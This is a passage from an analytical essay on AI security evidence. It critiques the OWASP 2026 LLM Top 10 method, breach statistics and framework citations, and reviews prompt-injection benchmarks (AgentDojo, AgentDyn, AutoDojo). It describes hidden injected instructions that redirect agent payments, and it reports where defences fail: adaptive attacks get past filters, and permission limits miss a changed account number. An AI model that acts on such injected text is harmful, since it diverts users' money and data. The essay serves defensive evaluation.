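However, these detection methods are more likely to find simple attacks. Google, Forcepoint and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for well-known phrases, so they would have missed a prompt optimised to look like ordinary text. Their results show that simple attacks are common, but not whether sophisticated ones are rare.

A good reply to the complaint is that laboratory work can reveal an attack before criminals use it. If defenders waited for incidents, the first victims would be unprotected. For example, researchers had suggested that attackers would hide instructions in white text on a white background, and Proofpoint later found a criminal tool that generates emails containing such text.

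The Cline case only partly supports the reply. The researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness, got no response from Cline and published it on 9 February, eight days before the malicious release. His work could have prevented the attack if Cline had acted in time, but his article may also have shown the attacker what to do.

The reply is a strong argument for studying attacks that nobody has yet seen in use, but a weaker one for asking every operator to defend against all of them. Hidden text takes almost no effort to try and needs no knowledge of the model, so it was likely to spread. An attack that requires access to the model's internals and weeks of expert work is less urgent for most operators, at least until somebody sells a tool that makes it easy.

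## How threats are ranked when expert votes and records disagree

Most organisations can't defend against every attack, so they have to decide which to deal with first. Many rely on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications to choose which risks get a control, a test or an audit. OWASP based earlier versions of the list on practitioners' judgment alone. For the third version, published on 4 August 2026, it also used public records of things that had gone wrong, and the two sources differed sharply on prompt injection.

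Lambros and Wilson (2026), who led the project, give the fullest account of the method in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They explain how they collected the records and compared them with the vote. Their paper is not an official OWASP document, and they ran the analysis before the list came out. Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*. Lambros and Wilson published enough of their data for others to check much of the work.

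### How OWASP built the list

The vote covered 20 candidates: the ten risks from the 2025 list, six new ones, and four narrower ones that OWASP folded into broader entries. About 29 practitioners scored each candidate for importance, and the project took the median rank. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, describes the vote as the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. OWASP does credit hundreds of experts, but they may have contributed without voting.

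To collect the records, Lambros and Wilson searched for AI-related keywords in three public databases of software flaws: CVE, GitHub's advisory database and OSV, which covers open-source software. They added cases from AIAAIC, the repository of AI incidents and controversies. Of the resulting 7,714 records, 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

Three language models then read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 candidates. Lambros and Wilson are inconsistent about records that fitted none of the candidates. They first write that the models could mark a record "out of scope", but later that the classifier behind the 2026 ranking put every record in a category.

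The raw counts needed correcting because the classifier made many mistakes. Its precision is the share of records in a category that really belong there, and its recall is the share of the records belonging there that it found. Roughly,

true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall.

If the classifier put 200 records in a category, half of them wrongly, and found only a quarter of those that belong, the corrected count would be 200 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 400. The actual model is more elaborate and gives a range for each category instead of one number. Precision was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern the numerical form in which many systems store text for searching. Low precision on its own should lower the estimate, because fewer of the labelled records belong, and only low recall raises it. Lambros and Wilson, however, write that low precision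 leads to large upward corrections.

The final step put the votes and the corrected rates on a common scale, weighting the votes at 75% and the records at 25%. This was repeated 16,000 times with different plausible values to see where each risk landed. Three of the ten risks on the list were ranked by vote alone because recall could not be estimated from the records. These were data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption (running up an operator's computing costs or exhausting its capacity).

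The weights were a judgment call. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the views of people who do the work. That is reasonable, but someone who trusted the voters less could just as reasonably have given their votes a weight of 50%.

### What other weights would do

A simpler calculation, which uses only the ranks, makes the effect of the weights easy to see. Lambros and Wilson ran a version of it too and got nearly the same order as with their full method. If w is the weight of the vote, then

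score = w × rank in the vote + (1 − w) × rank in the records,

and the lowest score comes first. Voters put prompt injection 1st and the records put it 12th, so its score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Misinformation came 13th in the vote and 2nd in the records, which gives 10.25. The table repeats the calculation for the five candidates on which the vote and the records disagreed most.

| Candidate | Vote only | 75% vote | 50% vote | 25% vote | Records only |
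|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 3.75 | 6.5 | 9.25 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Exploitation of MCP tools | 7 | 9.25 | 11.5 | 13.75 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 10.25 | 7.5 | 4.75 | 2 |
| Weaponised abuse of language models | 17 | 14.75 | 12.5 | 10.25 | 8 |

Prompt injection ranks above misinformation unless the weight of the expert vote drops below about 45%. At OWASP's weight of 75%, prompt injection would stay ahead even with the least favourable ranks in its 90% intervals (2nd in the vote and 18th in the records) and misinformation's most favourable ranks (9th and 1st). Prompt injection would score 6 and misinformation 7, and the lower score ranks higher. At equal weights, the same ranks would give prompt injection 10 and misinformation 5, so the order would be uncertain.

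Prompt injection's first place is less certain. A risk that came third in the vote and fifth in the records would score 3.5 and rank above it. Sensitive information disclosure is near the top of both rankings and comes first when Lambros and Wilson use ranks alone, but prompt injection comes first under their full method. They therefore report the two as joint leaders, whereas prompt injection alone is first in the published list.

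Persistent memory poisoning means planting false content in what an agent remembers between sessions. Voters ranked it fourth, and it scores better than misinformation under OWASP's weights, but it isn't in the published top ten. The working group held back all six new candidates, perhaps because OWASP has a separate list for agents. Readers who assume the top ten are the risks practitioners worry about most will therefore miss at least two, memory poisoning and the exploitation of MCP tools, which came seventh in the vote.

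The order at the bottom of the list means very little because Lambros and Wilson could not determine the order of the last four entries: misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. OWASP still numbered them seven to ten, and Infosecurity Magazine reported misinformation's move from ninth to seventh as significant. In the analysis, only excessive agency clearly moved, from sixth place into the group just below the top two.

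### What the 6,639 records are

Of the records, 6,297 (95%) come from the three databases of software flaws, so they are disclosed vulnerabilities and not necessarily attacks, although OWASP and Help Net Security both describe the records as real incidents. About 1.4% of all CVEs in Exploit Intel's tracker are known to have been exploited. At that rate, about 88 of these vulnerabilities would have been. The true share for AI software could well be different, and outsiders can't easily find it because the published records have internal identifiers instead of CVE numbers.

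The other 342 records come from AIAAIC. They are closer to incidents in the ordinary sense, although AIAAIC also accepts controversies and potential harm.

Many of the records aren't about language models. The three models' consensus placed 2,394 records, or 36%, outside all 20 categories. The whole collection has only 342 records of AI harm, so at least 2,052 of these must come from the databases of software flaws, where a keyword search picks up anything that mentions AI or machine learning. Lambros and Wilson describe the 2,394 records as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools and face recognition that misidentifies people, but that can't be true of most of them.

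A similar problem affects the category for weaponised abuse. Lambros and Wilson attribute its 863 records to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. Even if every AIAAIC record were in this category, the other 521 would be entries about software flaws, which seldom describe deepfakes. The classifier probably misfiled many of these entries.

Lambros and Wilson checked their classification against 46 incidents involving AI agents that a separate group at OWASP had collected. It reproduced only 26% of the label assignments, or about 12 of the 46 if each incident had one label. This is better than random guessing among 20 categories, but it is weak support for the labels. They call the result "corroboration, not proof", which overstates the evidence. The two groups may have understood the categories differently, which would mean the categories are too vague to use for counting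 incidents.

The human checks also depend heavily on one reviewer, the project's author, who judged 1,200 records, first without seeing the models' answers and then with them. The reviewer's first answer differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, or about 900, but the final answer differed in only 553. So in at least 347 cases, the reviewer switched to the models' answer after seeing it. The models may have been right in those cases, or the reviewer may have deferred to them. Only a second reviewer could help determine which, and Lambros and Wilson name the lack of one as their main limitation.

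They nevertheless conclude that the expert ranking is "robust", because relabelling the evaluation records with four language models did not change it. But the practitioners voted without any classifier, so relabelling the records could not have changed their votes and isn't evidence about the expert ranking. It is weak evidence that the ranking from the records doesn't depend on the choice of classifier. Lambros and Wilson name three of the four models as the ones that had classified the records in the first place, so only one was new. None of the four was as accurate as the original classifier, and the best scored 0.744 on a measure where the original scored 0.863. The four models also date from 2024 and 2025, so a stronger one might do better. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), from a project that also sorts incidents automatically, warns that language models occasionally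 invent details when they do this.

Comparing the expert vote with the records gave a weighted kappa of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings could agree moderately well or no better than chance. Some disagreement would be normal even with perfect data, because the voters scored importance, which presumably includes how much damage an attack does, while the records were only counted by category. A rare but disastrous attack should therefore rank higher in the vote than in the records.

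### Why prompt injection has so few records

Ranked by the records alone, prompt injection would fall outside the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and concludes from the low count that the defences are working.

It helps to split the count into three factors. If N is again the number of attempts, q their chance of success with controls in place, and r the chance that a success enters the records, then

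recorded successes = N × q × r.

The low number of recorded incidents can't by itself show that defences work. OWASP attributes it to defences stopping most attempts, but the number would be just as low if the databases recorded this kind of attack poorly, or if attackers seldom tried it and practitioners overrated the threat.

OWASP's explanation also fits these records badly. Most of them are disclosed flaws, which stay in CVE even when a company blocks attacks on its own system. Defence could reduce the number of entries only if developers built products in which researchers found fewer flaws. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* gives some evidence against that. It lists a series of disclosures from August 2025, including two against Google's coding agent Jules, all of which began by exposing a language model to untrusted content. These are proofs of concept from a year before OWASP's list,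 so they are weak evidence about criminals or current defences, but they don't suggest that prompt injection had become hard to find.

Heavy defence does not keep other risks out of the records either. Companies have spent heavily on protecting confidential data for decades, yet sensitive information disclosure is still near the top of the records. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs, a security company, that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong defence inside the model. OWASP could reply that the defence lies around the model, so an injection succeeds but does no harm. Such cases would rarely reach a database of harms, but the flaw could still get a CVE number.

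Lambros gives a different explanation in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). A CVE entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. Prompt injection often has no version to name and no patch to release, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. This fits Piao and colleagues' finding that some vendors' reporting policies exclude prompt injection.

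The labels may lower the count for prompt injection further, because each record goes into only one category. The classifier may file an injection that leaks data under disclosure, and one that makes an agent delete files under excessive agency. In OWASP's June 2026 report on AI agents, prompt injection is relevant to six of the ten categories of agent risk, and Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes it as the technique that ties most of the incidents together. Two months later, it ranked 12th in the records. Both can be true if the June report is based on how an attack starts and the August classification mostly on how it ends. The June evidence is fairly loose, however, since the article opens with the malicious LiteLLM packages, which reached users through the software supply chain.

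Practitioners may also overrate prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson accept that voters may be influenced by what they have read recently and by the previous list, which also ranked prompt injection first. Google and Khodayari and colleagues each searched the web for injected prompts and found mostly pranks and attempts to protect content, with few meant to steal anything. But the Cline attack shows that a single injection can have serious consequences, so a high rank could be justified even if serious attempts are rare.

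Researchers could tell the three explanations apart by putting decoy agents online, with inboxes and fake credentials, and giving a randomly chosen half of them the usual defences. They would also need the private case files of companies that investigate break-ins.

| Explanation | Agents without defences | Agents with defences | Private case files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence works (q is small) | Many serious attempts, many successes | Many attempts, few successes | Few successes |
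| Databases miss the attacks (r is small) | Many serious attempts, many successes | Many attempts, a fair number of successes | Many successes that no public database lists |
| Practitioners overrate the threat (N is small) | Few serious attempts | Few serious attempts | Few successes |

The results could be mixed, since all three explanations may be partly right, and attackers might ignore decoys that seem to hold nothing valuable. Lambros and Wilson released the text of 6,142 of the labelled records, and relabelling these by the first step of the attack would be a much easier way to start. If prompt injection then rose close to the top, the original labels would explain much of the gap.

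The best-supported explanation for now is that the databases are poorly suited to recording prompt injection. OWASP's explanation has the least support. Practitioners may also overrate prompt injection, but we can't tell from these records.

### Misinformation, where the records rank higher

The widest disagreement on the list is over misinformation, and here the expert votes place the threat lower than the records do. OWASP concludes that practitioners underrate the risk. It argues that model outputs now trigger actions in other systems, so a wrong answer leads to a wrong action, and that the records show this happening more often than the voters assumed.

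The records don't support OWASP's argument about agents. Lambros and Wilson attribute misinformation's high rank to the large number of AIAAIC records of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. In those cases, a person uses AI to deceive other people, and no application gives a wrong answer that sets off a harmful action. OWASP's argument may be correct, but it needs different evidence.

The rank is also doubtful. Nobody measured the classifier's precision on the AIAAIC records, so the model assumes it could be anything from 0 to 100%, with an average of 50%. For 16 of the 20 candidates, nobody measured recall on these records either. The model assumes that the classifier found only about 1% of the records that belonged in each of those categories, so each correctly labelled record stands for about 100. The original classifier also put too many records in the misinformation category. That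 category overlaps with weaponised abuse and with attacks through images, audio or video, so a political deepfake could belong to all three.

The vote and the count may disagree because practitioners underrate misinformation, because the classifier inflated its count, or because "misinformation" covered different things in each. A voter who was thinking of flaws in a company's chatbot, for example, had good reason to rank deepfakes low.

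A second reviewer could test this by going through the AIAAIC records and separating cases where someone acted on an application's false output from cases where someone used AI to make false content. At five minutes each, the 342 records would take less than 30 hours. If misinformation stayed near the top after the reviewer removed the second group and corrected the wrong labels, the result would support OWASP's claim. If it fell to about where the voters put it, the gap between votes and records would come from the categories. OWASP could also split the item in its next survey to find out whether practitioners rank the two kinds of case differently.

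OWASP treats the two disagreements unevenly. It explains away a low count for prompt injection but largely accepts a high count for misinformation, even though the misinformation count is based on weaker measurements. OWASP may be right about both, but each time it chose the interpretation that makes the risk look larger.

Operators have to set budgets before these tests are done. Lambros advises them to spend first where the vote and the records agree. Sensitive information disclosure is the clearest case. He also advises them to give more weight to data on their own exposure than to any published ranking, and argues that limiting what a model can reach is worth doing whether prompt injection ranks first or twelfth. The same limits should reduce the harm when a model acts on its own mistake, so the decision to adopt them depends little on where either risk ranks. The ranking matters more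 for spending on defenses against a single risk, such as a filter that only looks for injected instructions.

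## Whether the sources are independent of each other

Lambros's advice to spend first where the vote and the records agree makes sense only if the two sources are independent, meaning that neither one's evidence comes from the other. If the voters had formed their opinions by reading those records, the vote's agreement with them would add very little evidence.

Sources can depend on each other in three ways. They may cite each other, so that one observation appears in many documents. They may share authors or data. For example, Lambros and Wilson led OWASP's 2026 list and also wrote the analysis describing its expert ranking as robust. Or they may share a commercial interest, which can push their errors in the same direction even if none of them draws on the others.

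### Frameworks that cite each other

Garraghan found that the recommendations of OWASP, MITRE, the NCSC, NIST and Google overlap considerably, and that in several cases these frameworks cite each other. He suggests three possible reasons. The people who write frameworks work together and share ideas. Many frameworks exist to collate good practice, so some repetition is expected. And there is little detailed information about controls that worked in production, which leaves few original sources to cite.

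Collating is useful, and a careful collator may throw out bad advice. The mistake is to count each collation as a new confirmation.

Three later documents derive from the AI security guidelines of Britain's NCSC, so a control that appears in all four documents counts as only one independent recommendation. The NCSC published its guidelines in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed them, according to DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. DSIT based its draft code on those guidelines, according to its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, and ETSI then built its requirements on the code. DSIT also commissioned a guide to implementing the code, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version, according to Sotiropoulos in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

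Garraghan expected the sources to diversify as the field matured, but ETSI still referred to the same frameworks in 2025. OWASP used public records in 2026, which partly fits his prediction.

### From eleven sources to the experiments

Model hardening has eleven sources, and no other recommendation in Garraghan's review has more. The sources come from nine organisations: OWASP, MITRE, NIST, the NCSC, ENISA, Microsoft, Amazon, the Alan Turing Institute (a 2019 guide), and the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security (three documents). Four of the nine have frameworks among those that Garraghan found to overlap.

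Garraghan's entry cites five further publications for the techniques themselves. Bai and colleagues' survey of adversarial training (training a model on doctored inputs) summarises other people's experiments. Samangouei and colleagues' method, Defense-GAN, cleans an input before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. Feature squeezing, covered by the Xu and colleagues citation, also works on the input, by removing detail that an attacker could use. Judging by its title, Bunzel's paper is about detecting attacks, which is a separate recommendation on Garraghan's list. Only Wu and colleagues' paper appears to be an original study of training a model to withstand doctored inputs.

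The eleven sources in the review thus trace back to four original pieces of work, only one of which clearly fits the recommendation. Four understates the laboratory evidence, because researchers have studied adversarial training heavily and a survey of it covers many experiments. But eleven doesn't measure that evidence either. A proper count would require listing every paper that the eleven documents cite for hardening, removing the duplicates, and keeping those that measured an attack's success with and without hardening. Readers wouldn't have to do this work if the frameworks named the experiment beside each recommendation.

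### Distillation after 2016

Garraghan's definition of hardening includes distillation, which he also lists as a separate recommendation. Three of the four sources for distillation (OWASP, NIST and the BSI) are also among the eleven for hardening. The fourth is a general survey of deep learning and its applications.

Garraghan traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Hinton and colleagues, but they used distillation to make models smaller and less computationally demanding, not to protect them. Papernot and colleagues proposed it as a defence in 2015, in a paper Garraghan doesn't cite, and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. A year later, Carlini and Wagner adjusted the attack to the defence and found that a distilled network resisted targeted attacks no better than an ordinary one.

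All four of Garraghan's sources came out at least five years after that. His list doesn't distinguish sources that recommend distillation from those that only mention it, so some of the four may have warned against it. Still, the advice continued to appear, for instance among the measures listed for the Kaspersky attack. Anyone who copies a recommendation from an older list can easily miss the paper that refuted it. To his credit, Garraghan cites both sides.

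### How much eleven sources are worth

Statisticians have a standard formula for the value of sources that share errors. If n sources estimate the same quantity and the average correlation between their errors is r, then

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

The formula gives the number of fully independent sources whose average would be equally precise. With 11 sources and r = 0.8, it gives 11 / 9, or about 1.2.

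| Average correlation (r) | What 11 sources are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps. At r = 0.8, a hundred of them would be worth about 1.25.

The formula assumes that every source gives a numerical estimate, that their errors are about equally large, and that the reader gives each source the same weight. Frameworks fit these assumptions badly because they only include a control or leave it out. The value of 0.8 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation between these frameworks. We can't infer it from the overlap between their lists either, because eleven accurate sources would agree closely without copying from anyone. Still, under the formula, even a modest correlation of 0.2 makes eleven sources equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

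The formula also gives every document equal weight, so it is better to remove known duplicates before using it. If the BSI's three documents were exact copies of each other and all the other sources were independent, the formula would give 7.1, because the BSI's errors would count three times in the average. Merging the three documents first would leave nine independent sources.

### What security companies know and what they sell

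Much of the best evidence on real attacks, including the decoy data on Langflow, comes from companies that sell protection against them. We would know much less without their data, but these companies decide what to measure, what counts as an attack and which number goes in the headline, and they benefit commercially when the threat looks larger.

A source's commercial interest is a reason to check its figures, but not to discard them. Expel's estimate that 4.2% of AI flaws showed exploitation was misleading, but readers can see why from the tables Expel published. Proofpoint's doubts about how often criminals use prompt injection are more credible than a warning would have been, because they don't help Proofpoint sell anything.

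IBM, which sells security products and services, sponsors a yearly study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute carries out the research, and the 2025 study covered 600 breached organisations. *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that 13% of organisations had breaches involving their AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Few researchers could get that many breached organisations to take part, and most public databases have no comparable data.

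However, the study covers organisations that have had a data breach, so the 13% is not the share of all companies with an AI breach. The 97% has a more serious problem. It covers only victims, so the comparison group is missing. Let u be the share of similar organisations that lacked the control but weren't victims, out of all such non-victims. The odds of an AI breach without the control, divided by the odds with it, are then

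odds ratio = (0.97 / 0.03) ÷ (u / (1 − u)).

A ratio of 1 means that organisations without the control were no more likely to be victims.

| Share of non-victims lacking the control (u) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32 |
| 80% | 8.1 |
| 90% | 3.6 |
| 97% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.3 |

The 97% figure could occur whether the control works extremely well or does nothing. If u were 99%, victims would have been more likely than others to have the control.

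Some evidence suggests that u is high. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a web summary of the study, reports that 63% of all 600 organisations had no AI governance policies. A policy isn't an access control, so 63% can't go into the formula, but weak governance was evidently common well beyond the organisations that suffered AI breaches. The word "proper" is also a problem, because a company that has just suffered a breach through its AI system has good reason to conclude that its controls were not proper.

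The numbers are also small. Thirteen percent of 600 is 78 organisations, of which about two had proper controls, and the odds ratio depends heavily on those two. The figure from the 2026 study is 92%, as Joos (2026) reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*. If u were 90% in both years, the odds ratio would fall from 3.6 to 1.3. The 2026 figure rests on more cases, since over 20% of organisations had a breach targeting AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). But the new sample also lacks unbreached companies for comparison. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes it as 602 organisations "impacted by data breaches".

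American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* quotes IBM's 2025 report as stating that ungoverned systems "are more likely to be breached". That may well be true, but the report's finding that 97% of organisations whose breach involved AI lacked AI access controls doesn't show it without a comparison group. IBM could partly test the claim with its existing data by publishing the same percentage for organisations whose breach did not involve AI.

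IBM's cost figures are better because they include a comparison group. Among breached organisations, those with a lot of shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval) had breaches that cost $670,000 more on average than those with less, though the two groups probably differ in other ways too.

Repetition can make the 97% look better established than it is. *When AI becomes the weapon* (2025) repeats it, and two business schools published that article, first UNSW and then IMD. The 97% that appears at IBM, in American Banker and at both schools comes from the answers of about 78 organisations in one survey. Security companies also use each other's findings. Cybersecurity Dive describes a report by the security company Malwarebytes that cites IBM for the share of breaches involving AI and Anthropic for criminals' misuse of Claude.

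### How 80% of ransomware became AI-driven

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper dated 10 April, reported that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. The figure spread before anyone checked it and was later withdrawn. Two of the paper's four authors were affiliated with MIT and two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. The paper recommends using AI to quantify risk and cites a Safe Security web page in support.

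The exact figure is 2,272 attacks out of 2,811, or 80.83%. The 2,272 includes every attack in 2024 that the paper lists for eight ransomware groups it labels as users of AI. The paper counted all of these groups' attacks as AI-driven, whether or not AI played any part in them.

The paper presents the denominator, 2,811, as the total number of recorded attacks, but it equals the 2024 attacks of only ten groups, the eight plus Play and Medusa. Another table in the paper describes all ten as "AI-associated", and on that definition the share would have been 100%. The percentage therefore depends entirely on which groups the paper includes and how it labels them.

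The evidence for the labels was weak. For four of the eight groups, which carried out three-quarters of the supposedly AI-driven attacks, the paper cites advisories from CISA. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, notes that none of them mentions AI. For a fifth group, Akira, the source is a web page whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is not evidence about attacks in 2024.

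The figure appears in four publications but comes from one calculation, and the wording became stronger as it spread. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but its summary says AI drives them. *Newsletter #59* (2025) from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research group behind the paper, said that 80% of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) described the figure as the result of comprehensive real-world data. The headline of Rosenquist (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, doesn't mention the groups behind the attacks.

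The figure was discredited in late October, more than six months after the date on the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note saying it was being updated. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. AI use may be increasing, but the paper did not show this. Church's article *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* now has an editor's note explaining that MIT Sloan removed the article's references to the paper.

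The critics' sources need checking too. Both TechRadar and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* mention that Google's AI search summary contradicted the figure. Such a summary draws on other web pages, possibly including the critics' own, so it adds almost nothing to Beaumont's objection.

There is no evidence that Safe Security's interests caused the error, and the figure probably spread more because of the university's name than the company's. The paper included the tables needed to find the error.

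### Checks for a reader

Most of these problems can be found without special expertise:

- Follow a figure back to whoever first counted or measured something, and count that source once.
- Merge documents that come from the same organisation or grew out of the same draft.
- Open the original and see what kind of evidence it contains. A survey of other papers, a definition or a forecast is not an experiment.
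- Add up the rows of the tables. If the total matches a short list of hand-picked cases, the percentage applies only to them.
- When a report gives the share of victims who lacked a control, look for the same share among organisations that weren't victims.
- Find out what the authors and sponsors sell. Then see whether they published enough data for somebody else to repeat the calculation.
- Search for later papers that cite the original experiment, especially attacks on the defence it proposed, and check the publisher's page for a correction or withdrawal.

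## How controls are tested, and what the tests show

Tracing a recommendation back to its original experiment helps only if the experiment tested the control well. For controls specific to AI, nearly all of these experiments are done in a laboratory. Some of the most developed concern prompt injection.

### How a benchmark scores usefulness and security

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks for comparing systems. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used one for agents that read untrusted text. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the data contains an attacker's hidden instruction to send money elsewhere.

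AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases: 240 in the workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in the travel agency and 144 in the bank. Each agent gets three scores:

- the share of user tasks it completes when there is no attack
- the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
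- the share of security cases in which it does what the attacker wanted (the attack success rate)

Code computes the scores, for instance by checking the simulated bank account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

The scores need to be read together, since an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure, and a weak model can look secure because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. A low attack success rate is therefore good evidence for a control only if attacks on the same model succeed much more often without it.

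Small details in an attack's wording also affect how often it succeeds. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, an injected message succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it addressed both the user and the model by the right name, but in only about 23% when it got one of the names wrong. A researcher who tested a control with a carelessly worded attack could easily credit the control for a low success rate that was partly due to the wording.

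Benchmarks also contain mistakes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the injected text replaced the details of the bill the user wanted to pay. No agent could complete that task, so even a control that caught the attack would get no credit for usefulness.

### Filters, training and limits on permissions

A filter checks outside text for injected instructions before the agent acts on it. In the original AgentDojo tests, adding one to GPT-4o cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but false alarms made the agent much less useful. A limit on permissions, which made the agent choose its tools before reading any outside text and blocked the rest, did about as well, at 7.5%. This works well if the user wants an email read and the attacker wants one sent. It can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases.

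AgentDojo is an easy test for controls that fix a plan in advance, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 security cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The table shows results for GPT-4o, except in the last two rows.

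| Control | Type | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Permission limits | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent | Permission limits | 7% | 6% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | Permission limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
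| DRIFT | Permission limits | 30% | 27% | 0.8% |
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | – | 10% | 6% | 12% |
| Meta SecAlign (trained from Llama 3.3 70B) | Model training | 55% | 53% | 9% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything else. It stopped every attack, but it also kept the agent from completing any tasks. DRIFT also starts with a plan, but a second component can approve departures from it. With DRIFT, GPT-4o kept more than half of its usefulness.

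Whether DRIFT is worth that loss depends on how often the agent meets an attack. Let V be the value of a completed task, A the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, and H the harm of a successful attack. DRIFT pays for itself if

A × (0.378 − 0.008) × H > (0.533 − 0.300) × V,

which means that A × H must be more than about 0.63 × V. If one task in 1,000 meets an attack and a completed task is worth $5, a successful attack has to cost a little over $3,000. That is plausible for an agent with access to a company's bank account but not for one that sorts newsletters. The benchmark supplies the two differences in brackets, but it can't supply A, because the researchers attack the agent in every security case.

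The training probably helped more than the attack success rates suggest. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions from the user and not from the data, had an attack success rate only three percentage points lower than the original model's. But the original completed so few tasks that it would have failed at many of the attackers' tasks too. GPT-4o was about as useful as Meta SecAlign, and attacks on it succeeded four times as often, although comparing two different models is weak evidence about the effect of training. On AgentDojo, attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded only 1.9% of the time, so the result also depends heavily on the benchmark.

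AgentDyn may overstate the usefulness lost to permission limits as much as AgentDojo understates it, since few real agents have to replan in every task. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because otherwise they kept stopping. That instruction removed a control many operators could use, which is to have a person approve risky actions. An agent with routine tasks might lose much less usefulness than the table suggests, and its operator could check by running it on those tasks with the control in place and no attack.

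Controls also add time and expense. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 33 needed extra computation. In the paper's own tests with a small OpenAI model, a control called Task Shield made the agent take about three times as long. Another, Progent, made the agent faster, but mostly because it gave up early.

In tests, Progent, which limits an agent's permissions, nearly always stopped attacks that tried to make the agent use a different tool. It did little against attacks that kept the same tool but changed a detail, such as the account number in a payment the user had asked for. A check on whether the agent may send money can't catch this, because the agent has that permission.

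### Attacks the benchmarks leave out

All five established benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined use attacks built from fixed templates. Many published defences, including distillation, are far weaker against attackers who adapt to them than the original tests suggested. NIST therefore advises evaluators to use attacks optimised for the system under test.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With no control, a fixed attack succeeded in less than 10% of cases. Adding PIGuard reduced this to 0.0%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite the filter, more than the fixed attack did without it. Someone who saw only the fixed test would have wrongly concluded that the filter gave complete protection in exchange for the lost tasks.

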